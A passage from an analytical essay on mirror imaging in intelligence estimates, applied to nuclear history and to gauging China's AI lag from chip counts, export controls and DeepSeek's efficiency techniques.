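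Some attention to American practice would have helped. The Army's rocket specialists called the tubes' tolerances excessive without knowing what tolerances comparable American rockets required. The estimate treated the price of up to $17.50 a tube as a sign of high priority, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 a tube, even without the tight tolerances.

The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed any judgment, and all the analysts it interviewed denied that it had. But SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States* records that the commissioners said they were not authorised to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence. Analysts may also be unaware of what influences their own thinking.

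Jervis also rejects the charge. According to Hudson Institute's *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, he points out that people throughout the agencies reacted with surprise and disbelief when troops found no weapons, which they would hardly have done if they had knowingly slanted their reports. In a reply to a critic, quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, he adds that the agencies never accepted the administration's view that Saddam had links with terrorists. This argument is weaker, since an agency could resist pressure on one question and yield on another where it already half agreed.

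On the other side, Rovner (2007), in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, argues that domestic politics strongly affects the likelihood of such pressure, and includes Iraq among his cases. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) judged that the agencies' picture of the nuclear programme had been generally accurate before 2002. A change that year, as the administration prepared for war, would fit with pressure. But the CIA had already decided by July 2001 that the tubes were probably for centrifuges, so pressure is unlikely to be the source of that view, though it may have made analysts more confident in it.

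### From one error to the other

The move from complacency in 1990 to alarm in 2002 fits a theory that the political scientist Cullen Nutt published in 2019. Bakich (2019, *Article Review 119*) explains that, under this theory, an agency that has recently missed a nuclear programme lowers its standard of proof, while one that has recently raised a false alarm demands an airtight case.

Nutt compares American and Israeli judgments of Syria, which was building a reactor with North Korean help. Israeli intelligence had missed Libya's nuclear programme, which Libya agreed to give up in 2003, and it pursued the signs in Syria urgently. The American agencies had just been wrong about Iraq. Until Israel gave them photographs from inside the building in 2007, they held that nothing significant had changed, although they were watching the same site and had very similar information. Even then they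 had only "low confidence" that Syria had a weapons programme.

Bakich doubts that agencies react so consistently. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were a far worse surprise than any missed reactor, so by Nutt's theory American analysts should have been quick to believe reports linking Iraq to al-Qaeda. They remained sceptical, while political officials pressed the case. With so few cases, the theory is only suggestive, but it gives a reason to expect that analysts who have underrated a rival will overrate one next time, as some may now be doing with Chinese AI.

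### What the home side's path is worth as a first guess

Dawes argued that one's own choice is evidence about other people's. When one's own side is the only known case, his argument gives a two-in-three chance that a rival will take the same route. The history of nuclear weapons happens to match that estimate. Nine other states have built nuclear weapons since the United States tested its first, which used plutonium. The Soviet Union, Britain, France, India and North Korea also began with plutonium, and historians believe that Israel did too. China, South Africa and Pakistan began with uranium. Guessing the American route would therefore have been right six times out of nine.

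The exact match is luck, since there are only nine states and several of them had help from an earlier one or spied on it. The proportion has also fallen over time, as other ways of enriching uranium became available. Two of the last three states to succeed used uranium, as did Iraq and Libya, which both failed. Two in three is still a reasonable starting point for a rival about whom little is known, but analysts may treat it as more than that. *The World Is More Uncertain than You Think* (2025), which assessed about 2,000 national security officials, found that overconfidence is common among them.

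A country's own schedule is a less reliable guide to a rival's. The CIA's analysts would have predicted the date of the Soviet bomb more accurately if they had treated the American pace as the middle of a wide range instead of the fastest possible.

The home country's own aims deserve the least weight in judging what a rival wants. Miller's data cover American assessments of 34 countries, most of which had the means to attempt a bomb or had an ally or rival with one. Only France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and South Africa went on to build nuclear weapons. An analyst who assumed that all 34 would want the bomb, as the United States had, would have been wrong about most of them, however well he understood the engineering.

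## How is a rival's AI progress estimated from its computing power?

American analysts judged the Lanzhou plant by its floor space because they could photograph the building but not the machinery inside. Similarly, outsiders judge Chinese AI by counting chips, which they can partly see, and using the count to estimate how many months China is behind the American frontier.

### Why analysts count compute

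Compute is easier to count than talent, data or ideas. Nvidia designs most of the best AI chips and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, so sales and shipments give a rough idea of how many exist and who has them. Governments can also restrict compute. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and according to the non-profit 80,000 Hours, the American and Dutch governments have kept those machines out of China since 2019.

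Compute is a good measure of a rival's AI progress only if it is related to capability. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes compute as the "principal unit of measurement" for technological competition between the United States and China. It says that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips and cites expert estimates that a single frontier model could need millions by 2030. The paper argues that at that scale China could no longer keep up by pooling whatever chips it can find.

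The policy paper *2028* (2026) from Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, claims that most past gains in AI capability came from using more compute. Some observers expect a chip shortage to push Chinese companies to find better algorithms. Anthropic replies that better algorithms multiply the effect of compute but do not replace it. It also argues that companies need compute to find better algorithms, because researchers test ideas by running experiments, so a lead in compute grows into a lead in algorithms.

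The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, makes a similar argument about talent. It calculates that if AI systems multiplied the number of first-rate researchers by 1,000, progress would speed up only 25 times, because the researchers would be waiting for compute. It concludes that China would gain little from having two to four times as much talent as the United States. The figure of 25 comes from the group's own model and supports this conclusion less well than the group suggests. If the same relation held for smaller increases, doubling the talent would speed up progress about 1.4 times and quadrupling it about 1.9 times, which would be a useful advantage in a close race.

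Anthropic has a commercial interest in the argument, since it competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter controls on their access to chips. But executives at leading Chinese AI companies have also said that they expect to fall further behind for lack of chips. Their interest is the opposite of Anthropic's, since complaining may help them get more chips. An analyst who relies on their statements is not mirror imaging when he assumes that Chinese companies need more compute than they have, but he would need other evidence to assume that they need as much as American companies use.

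### From a compute ratio to a number of months

Suppose an American company has *R* times as much compute as a Chinese one, and both have the same algorithmic efficiency. The American company's effective compute is then also *R* times as large. If it has been growing by a factor of *g* each year, then *t* years ago it was smaller than today by a factor of *g*ᵗ. The American company was level with today's Chinese company when *g*ᵗ was equal to *R*. Solving for *t* and converting to months gives:

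months = 12 × ln(R) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Each doubling of the American advantage adds the same number of months, whether from 2 to 4 times or from 16 to 32 times.

The most widely cited estimate of this kind comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, the institute found that the top American AI companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. From the way capability has risen with compute in the past, it calculated that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. In the formula, these two numbers correspond to a *g* of about 13:

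12 × ln(16) / ln(13) = 12 × 2.77 / 2.56 ≈ 13

Effective compute would grow 13-fold in a year if, for example, compute grew a little over fourfold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. An analyst who thought effective compute grew only fivefold a year would get a much longer lead from the same count of chips:

12 × ln(16) / ln(5) = 12 × 2.77 / 1.61 ≈ 21

Faster American growth gives a shorter American lead because a fast-growing company passed through its rival's present level more recently. Both calculations also assume the Chinese company has today's best algorithms. The AI Futures Project defends that assumption by arguing that algorithmic secrets leak through published papers and researchers who change jobs.

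### What the formula assumes about the rival

The conversion depends on the assumption that both sides turn compute into capability in the same way. If Chinese companies got twice as much out of each chip as American ones, the effective ratio would be 8 and the lead would shrink from 13 months to less than 10. If they got half as much, the ratio would be 32 and the lead would grow to 16 months.

*Keeping up with the GPTs*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, describes three ways companies with little compute can keep up. They can improve algorithms and data faster than their rivals, copy their rivals' innovations, or use their rivals' models, for instance through distillation. These methods affect the competition only if they help the company with less compute much more than the one with more. An improvement that doubles both companies' efficiency leaves the ratio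 between them at 16.

Companies on the same side also convert compute into capability at different rates. Epoch AI has published a table of many models' estimated training compute and their scores on its capability index. Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and scored 147.4. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or one eighty-sixth as much, and scored 148.2. With a ratio of 86 and a *g* of 13, the formula gives a lag of 21 months, but Moonshot released its model six and a half months after Grok 4.

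This may not mean that Chinese companies are far more efficient, because OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 with less than a seventh of Grok 4's compute. Epoch AI marks both American compute figures as speculative and counts only single training runs. Even so, an analyst who expects a Chinese company to need "American" amounts of compute has to specify which American company he is using for comparison.

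A count of chips also doesn't show how companies divide them between developing models and serving customers. Suppose American companies use half their compute to serve customers and Chinese companies, which have fewer customers, use a quarter. If American companies had 16 times as much compute overall, they would have about 11 times as much for research and training, and their expected lead would fall from 13 months to 11. These shares are invented because companies in both countries mostly keep the real ones private.

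### How far behind Chinese models test

Analysts can check the formula against tests of released models. Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests. Epoch AI estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, then finds the capability that best explains a model's results. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

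A lag of seven months is about half the 13 months expected from the chip count. With a *g* of 13, it corresponds to an effective compute ratio of about 4.5, so Chinese companies were doing as well as if they had three and a half times the compute in the IFP count. The IFP attributes half of the expected 13-month lead to distillation, which would roughly account for the difference. But better Chinese algorithms, chips missing from the count, or a wrong value of *g* could produce the same discrepancy, and the two numbers alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

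More recent measurements are similar or a little lower. In November 2026, 80,000 Hours put the lag at about six and a half months. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

The most detailed recent calculation is in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) by the blogger scaling01, who examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 in the days after its July release. Kimi K3's preliminary score fell between those of two OpenAI models from February and March, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. A trend line fitted through many models gave a gap of about six months. On another index, from Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. More than half of that index's weight is on short coding problems and tasks in which a model acts as an agent, and Chinese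 developers do especially well on these.

All these figures are lags, or backward-looking gaps. A forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present capability. The two are equal if both sides improve at the same steady rate, but they differ when the leader jumps ahead. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scaling01 places well above Kimi K3. This did not change the backward-looking gap, because American companies had already passed Kimi K3's level in February or March. The forward-looking gap was much longer. If Chinese models as a group stay on their trend, they will match Mythos Preview about 11 months after its release, with a plausible range of nine to 14 months. Moonshot's own trend implies a gap of about nine months.

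For a forward-looking gap, *g* in the formula has to be the follower's growth rate instead of the leader's. American growth is easier to measure, but an analyst who uses it for both sides without evidence from China is mirror imaging. If the American company's effective compute has grown 13-fold a year and the Chinese company's will grow only fivefold, a 16-fold American advantage puts the Chinese company 13 months behind today's frontier, but it will need 21 months to reach it.

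Test results also leave out models that companies have finished but not released. Epoch AI counts from the date of public release, and American companies often use their best models internally for months first. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, selected partners got the model in April, and the public got a model of similar strength, Claude Fable 5, in June. Chinese companies seem to release theirs sooner. For this reason, one ChinaTalk writer adds two months to the American lead, a personal estimate that would raise a measured lag of seven months to nine. Longer delays by American companies would hide more of their lead, and the hidden part is hardest to estimate when those companies are most cautious about release.

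### Counting China's chips

The ratio of 16 may also be wrong. Estimates of the American advantage range from about threefold to fiftyfold, partly because analysts count different things. CSIS expected the United States to have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. American chips are better on average, so the advantage in compute was larger than the advantage in chip numbers. The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI compute and China 15 per cent. An October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis, cited by Just Security, put the American share at about 74 per cent. Anthropic quotes a study that predicts an elevenfold advantage if Washington tightens its restrictions. 80,000 Hours reports that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI compute as China, a figure that excludes the foreign compute Chinese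 companies buy, rent or smuggle.

The table shows the leads that the formula gives for each ratio. These are not forecasts by the organisations named.

| Source | What it compares | Ratio | Months if g = 13 | Months if g = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | AI chips in each country, end of 2025 | 3.1 | 5 | 8 |
| AI Futures Project | Shares of world AI compute, 2024 | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| Anthropic | Access to compute under tighter controls | 11 | 11 | 18 |
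| IFP, as reported by ChinaTalk | Compute of the leading companies | 16 | 13 | 21 |
| 80,000 Hours | Compute made by each country | 50 | 18 | 29 |

CSIS and the AI Futures Project both doubt that national totals are the right measure, because a company can train a model only on the chips it can bring together. The AI Futures Project put Google's share of the world's advanced compute at about 15 per cent, OpenAI's at 5 to 10, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's at barely 1. If Beijing put two-thirds of the country's compute into one project, that project would have 10 per cent of the world total, compared with 15 to 20 per cent for the largest American company. The American company would have at most twice as much compute, and the group forecast that China would then stay three to six months behind. It expected this concentration to begin in 2026, though Chinese compute still seems to be spread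 among several competing companies.

Chinese companies also get chips that are hard to count. The CSIS figure leaves out smuggled chips and most of what Chinese companies rent abroad. American prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China, according to Anthropic. Chinese companies also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. Nvidia makes these cards for gaming and design work, and they fall just below the export limits, but they can run AI models.

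The largest known leak of chips to China came through an order that looked legal. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that TSMC made about 3 million dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip, for a Chinese company secretly acting for Huawei, China's leading chip designer. RAND puts their computing power at about a million Nvidia H100 chips, and says that even the highest estimates of smuggling were typically in the tens of thousands. CSIS put the combined holdings of the five leading American developers at 2.2 million H100s at the end of 2024. Anyone who counted Chinese compute without knowing about the TSMC order would have missed the equivalent of nearly half those holdings.

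Huawei's output is uncertain as well. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei's 2026 production at 4 per cent of Nvidia's, measured by total processing power. Huawei is short of the fast memory that AI chips need, and has used Chinese-made memory in only about 16 per cent of its AI chips this year. The rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* estimates that the network connecting Huawei's chips has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's, though the gap is shrinking. Chips that spend time waiting for data do less useful work, so a count of operations per second overstates what Huawei's customers can do with them.

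Spending gives a rough check on estimates of a rival's computing power. In testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan compared Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. The AI Futures Project estimated that Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025, and that American controls made their compute about 60 per cent more expensive. If both estimates are right, Chinese companies were buying about one-sixth as much compute as American ones.

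The formula uses a logarithm, which dampens errors in the count. With a *g* of 13, an analyst who misses half of China's compute will overstate the lead by a little over three months. That is still a large error when the measured lag is only six or seven months.

### The curbs on renting abroad

Renting is now the biggest source of American compute for Chinese companies, according to 80,000 Hours. These companies have mainly used data centres in Malaysia and Singapore, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding training data, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it.

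Until November 2026, American export rules covered the sale of chips but did little to restrict their remote use. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS 2026) then issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting round the controls by using data centres in third countries. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the centre will give a company headquartered in China access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Chips already installed abroad can fall under the rule if their use changes. Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

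The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100s, far below the 100,000 chips that CSIS gives for the largest American training runs. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for social media users, so a company that runs one might be able to disguise other work as part of it.

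Lawyers also doubt that the government has the power to do this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised companies that providing computing capacity was outside its rules, and had backed a bill in Congress that would give it this authority. If a court strikes down the rule, Chinese companies may keep most of their rented compute. If the rule survives and halves the total compute they use, the American advantage in the IFP estimate would rise from 16 to 32 times, and the expected lead would rise from 13 to 16 months.

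The Business Times has already reported delays in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing people familiar with the companies' plans. Zhipu, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai, planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but has not, and the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot, which mostly rents compute abroad, expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access entirely, and Kimi K4 might not appear until about mid-2027. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall behind by up to nine months.

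Moonshot's forecast is useful because it comes from a Chinese company's own planning rather than a formula based on American experience. It supports the view that compute is a real constraint, though the sources are anonymous and the company hasn't yet lost its access. Zhipu's delay is weaker evidence. Its model was already late before the rule took effect, partly because American companies had made distillation harder, and Zhipu has meanwhile released a smaller model that it claims can match much larger ones. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be difficult to tell how much is due to the loss of compute, because American companies restricted distillation within months of the American government restricting rentals.

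## How far can better algorithms make up for fewer chips?

Chinese companies trail the American frontier by about half as many months as you would expect from the number of chips they have. One possible reason is that they get more capability out of each chip. People who believe this usually point to DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that released two models in the winter of 2024–25 and said they had cost remarkably little to train.

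### V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024. It trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. DeepSeek put the cost at about $5.6 million, assuming each chip rented for $2 an hour. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which it made by training V3 further to work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model, known as a reasoning model, with o1 in September 2024. Shortly after R1's release, Epoch AI found it roughly level with o1, with o1 scoring higher on six of the 11 benchmarks for which DeepSeek reported both models' results.

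Nvidia's shares fell by almost 17 per cent on 27 January. The company lost $589 billion in market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). Investors worried that American companies would not need all the chips they were planning to buy if a Chinese company could train a good model so cheaply.

Much of the alarm came from comparing figures that measure different things. The $5.6 million covers only V3's final training run. DeepSeek said the figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and it also excludes salaries and the cost of buying chips instead of renting them. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, points out that Anthropic spent only tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet but had to raise billions to pay for experiments, data and staff as well.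 Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending in January 2026 before going public, and Epoch AI found that final training runs used less than half of each company's computing power for research and development.

DeepSeek first disclosed the cost of developing R1 from V3 in a peer-reviewed version of its paper in *Nature*. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* gives the figure as $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the underlying model. According to Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *DeepSeek-R1*, the first stage used 512 chips for 198 hours, or about 101,000 chip-hours, and later stages brought the total to 147,000. That total excludes earlier trials of the method on a smaller model, which used other chips.

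In January 2025 Epoch AI had estimated that the same stage cost about $1 million, more than three times the actual figure. It assumed that DeepSeek generated 65,536 answers for each training step, as the company had in an earlier project, but the real number was 512. The mistake barely affected the estimate for the whole model, since V3 accounted for most of the cost.

Epoch AI's estimate of R1's compute starts from a rule of thumb that training takes six arithmetic operations per token for each active parameter. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and V3 used 37 billion parameters at a time on 14.8 trillion tokens:

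6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI estimated that the first round of R1's reasoning training used 0.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which brings the model's total to about 4 × 10²⁴. Its guess for o1 is ten times as much, 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That guess assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used little compute for the reasoning training, and OpenAI has confirmed neither. The tenfold gap is therefore much less certain than the figure for R1.

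### How DeepSeek saved compute

*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025) credits several methods for the efficiency of V3 and R1. Of the three that matter most here, one saves compute in training, another saves memory when the model is in use, and the third reduces the resources needed to teach a model to reason.

In an ordinary language model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. DeepSeek's V3 instead uses a mixture-of-experts design, which Google researchers had applied to language models years earlier. Most of its layers contain 256 blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small component picks eight of them for each token. One further expert processes every token. Only 37 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters are active for any one token. Since training compute depends on the active parameters, V3 has the capacity of a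 very large model but takes far less arithmetic to train than an ordinary model of the same size.

But the experts sit on different chips, which have to exchange data for almost every token. The H800 was poorly suited to this because Nvidia had slowed the connections between chips to satisfy the export rules. Chips in the same server could exchange about 100 gigabytes a second, compared with 225 for the H100 sold elsewhere. Epoch AI calculated that one part of this traffic could have taken 11 days over the slower network between servers, and that all of it could have taken longer than the 55 days that training actually took.

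DeepSeek's engineers worked around the problem by having the chips calculate while data was on its way and by arranging for neighbouring experts to be active at the same time. Even so, the chips did only about 23 per cent of the arithmetic they were capable of. Epoch AI concluded that V3's high cost was what needed explaining.

The second technique, multi-head latent attention (MLA), saves memory. A model uses all the earlier tokens in a text to calculate the next one. To avoid repeating work, the chip stores numbers for each earlier token, and in a long conversation these fill its memory. MLA compresses the numbers for storage and expands them when the model needs them. If they take up a tenth of the space, the same memory can hold the numbers for ten times as much text. MLA requires more arithmetic, so on long texts V3 is usually limited by calculation speed, whereas most other models are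 limited by memory.

The third technique is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. For R1 the training went roughly like this:

1. The model received a problem whose answer the researchers could check automatically, such as a maths question or a programming task with tests.
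2. It generated 16 answers, each with its reasoning.
3. A program gave each answer a reward, mainly for being correct.
4. The training software compared each reward with the rest of the group and adjusted the parameters to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. A penalty stopped the model from drifting too far from an earlier version of itself.

The comparison in the last step uses this formula:

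score = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and four of the 16 answers are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If 12 answers are correct, each correct one scores only about +0.6, because correct answers are now common. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the method needs a good model to start with. Epoch AI considered V3 the hard part of making R1.

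The usual method, PPO, compares each answer's reward with the reward predicted by a second model, which is usually about as big as the one being trained. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that without this second model, the chips have to hold two copies of the parameters instead of three. Guo and colleagues add that the second model is hard to train when the only reward comes at the end of a long answer.

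During training, the first version of R1 went from solving 15.6 per cent of the problems in a 2024 American school mathematics competition to 77.9 per cent. Its answers also grew longer, and it checked its work more often, although the researchers had not given it examples of either.

### Which part was a surprise?

American policymakers had not expected China to compete at this level, according to Langan Riekhof and Lin. In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said that the United States was two or three years ahead. Nvidia's share price depended on investors' forecasts of how many chips AI companies would buy.

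Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* points out that OpenAI made o1 by taking a conventional model and training it further to reason, and that DeepSeek did the same with V3. An analyst who assumed that a Chinese company would follow the American technical route would have been right in this case.

R1 came out four months after OpenAI first showed o1, which surprised anyone who shared Schmidt's view. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American companies in software efficiency, a much smaller gap than two years.

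Specialists disagreed about the cost of training DeepSeek V3. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* calls many of the technical details "shocking and extremely unexpected", partly because they made Meta look wasteful with its chips. SemiAnalysis was less impressed, because people were comparing V3 with GPT-4o, which was seven months older, and developers need less compute for the same result as methods improve. Prices added to the confusion. DeepSeek charged $2.20 for a million tokens of R1's output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1's, but Epoch AI thought this reflected OpenAI's profit margin more than any difference in efficiency.

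The evidence was available before Nvidia's shares fell. DeepSeek had published GRPO in February 2024 and MLA a few months later, and V3's training cost had been public for a month. That month's delay suggests that investors had not paid attention to the evidence, rather than that they had rejected it because American companies did things differently. If so, the market's surprise fails the second part of the strict test for mirror imaging.

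Many people then suspected DeepSeek of hiding how much compute it had used. Epoch AI reports that one reason was V3's performance, which seemed too good for the stated amount. Meta's Llama 3 70B had used about twice as much compute and performed significantly worse. Anyone who rejected DeepSeek's figure on those grounds was using the efficiency of an American model to judge a Chinese one. They had better evidence available, because DeepSeek had published the model's design and the size of its training data, from which outsiders could calculate the compute. Accepting the figure would have changed their estimate of what a Chinese company needs, so this reasoning meets all three conditions.

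There were better reasons for doubt. For example, DeepSeek had an interest in looking efficient, and SemiAnalysis believed it had a much larger stock of chips. But in March 2025 Gregory Allen of CSIS concluded that DeepSeek's innovations were real, according to Lim (2025) in *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have 'narrowed' AI gap with U.S*. American companies had discovered some of them independently, and others were new.

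### Does a shortage of chips lead to better algorithms?

DeepSeek's success does not show that algorithms can close the gap in general. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI essay on how companies with little compute can keep up, doubts that better algorithms favour those companies over rivals with more compute. Suppose an American company has ten times as much compute as a Chinese one, and the Chinese company finds a method that triples its efficiency. The American company's advantage falls to 3.3 times, but returns to ten as soon as it adopts the method, which is easy if the Chinese company has published it.

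The case for scarcity is that it forces researchers to be inventive. A company with few chips has a strong reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of compute. A company about to spend heavily on one training run may prefer a tested recipe, because failure would cost much more. DeepSeek's engineering around the H800's slow connections fits this account well.

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compares Chinese and American research before and after the United States restricted chip sales in October 2022. Chinese researchers shifted their attention towards areas such as compressing models, running them more efficiently and adapting them by changing only a few parameters. The timing is consistent with the restrictions having caused the shift but doesn't prove it. Most of this work also concerns adapting and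 running existing models, whereas a company that wants to reach the frontier has to train better ones.

Ho thinks companies with more chips have the advantage. Like Anthropic, he stresses how much compute experiments need, since AI companies use most of their compute on them. Some methods work much better at large scale, so a company without enough compute for large tests may not discover them, and it gains less from them if it does. Ho adds that American companies can also pay more for talent. Junior researchers earn roughly $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. Google and OpenAI developed the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, as well as the scaling laws and the first reasoning models.

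That record is weaker evidence than it looks. Ho concedes that these discoveries may not have needed much compute, in which case something else may explain why the companies made them. The belief that good research needs as much compute as Americans use could also be mirror imaging if it rests only on American experience.

But Chinese researchers say much the same about their own companies. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reports on a conference in Beijing that January. Lin Junyang, who led the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones. He said that meeting daily customer demand already took up most of Chinese companies' compute, while OpenAI was putting huge resources into the next generation of research. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who had become chief AI scientist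 at Tencent, agreed that Chinese companies were expert at getting a lot out of a few chips, but he thought they lacked the willingness to take risks on a new approach.

A company can also copy what the leaders discover. Ho's best example is AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins and astonished researchers in late 2020. DeepMind had released only a general description of it, but within about seven months a small academic team had built its own version, RoseTTAFold. RoseTTAFold scored 80 per cent on a standard test, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90, and Ho estimates that it took about half as much compute to train.

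Copying a new method still takes time. Even a company that understood it on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep advancing in the meantime. Rich companies copy too. Ho has heard secondhand that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of the announcement of o1.

If copying saved followers most of the cost of research, they would spend a larger share of their compute on final training runs than leaders do. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax does but Z.ai does not, and two companies are too few to settle the question.

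Ho concludes that companies with a tenth of the compute probably cannot make up the whole difference. He thinks training on the outputs of stronger models is the way of saving compute that favours these companies most. Their own better algorithms do less to close the gap, because everyone benefits from them. His argument explains why a company with few chips is unlikely to overtake the leaders, but it doesn't rule out staying a few months behind them indefinitely.

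### How fast do algorithms improve?

In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months, so efficiency was nearly tripling each year. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that efficiency was quadrupling each year.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post, rejects both claims. It attributes perhaps a tenfold gain since 2018 to better learning algorithms in the narrow sense, not counting the Transformer, which is less than 1.4-fold a year over seven years. The post also mentions nanochat, a recent program that trains a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 for one six-hundredth of the cost. That is about a 2.6-fold saving each year, but part of it comes from cheaper and faster chips. The disagreement is partly about what to count, since better data and better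 use of the hardware also save compute without changing how the model learns.

At a threefold annual improvement, a company with one-tenth of the leader's compute would need 25 months to match the leader's present model, assuming that its compute stayed the same:

12 × ln(10) / ln(3) ≈ 25

At a fourfold improvement it would need 20 months. Chinese companies have actually taken about seven. If they matched the same capability with a tenth of the training compute, they improved efficiency tenfold in seven months, or about 52-fold a year:

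10^(12/7) ≈ 52

The result depends heavily on the ratio of ten, which comes from the uncertain guess about o1. With a ratio of four, the improvement would be about 11-fold a year, still several times the estimates for the whole field.

Catching up is faster for several reasons. The first company to reach a level of capability often uses more compute than it needs, because nobody yet knows the best method. A follower can choose from methods that others have already tested, and can train on the leader's outputs. It may also concentrate on the skills that benchmarks measure, which makes it look closer to the leader than it is. Some of a follower's efficiency also comes from advances that the whole field made in the meantime. For example, V3 came out seven months after GPT-4o, long enough for efficiency to nearly double if it triples each year. That would account for a factor of about two in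 the tenfold gap between R1 and o1. The remaining factor of about five would have to come from DeepSeek's own work, the advantages of following, or an error in the guess about o1.

Analysts who confuse these rates can underestimate or overestimate a Chinese company. If they apply the general rate, they will expect the company to be about two years behind, much as CIA analysts expected the Soviet bomb years later than it came. If they assume that the company will keep improving 50-fold a year, they will predict that it soon overtakes the Americans, even though most of the advantages of following disappear once it catches up.

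### When AI systems do the research

Compute may matter more once AI systems do much of the work of AI research. At present a company needs chips to run experiments and people to design them, and a Chinese company can hire as many good researchers as an American one. But AI systems that do research run on chips, so a company with more chips can run more of them.

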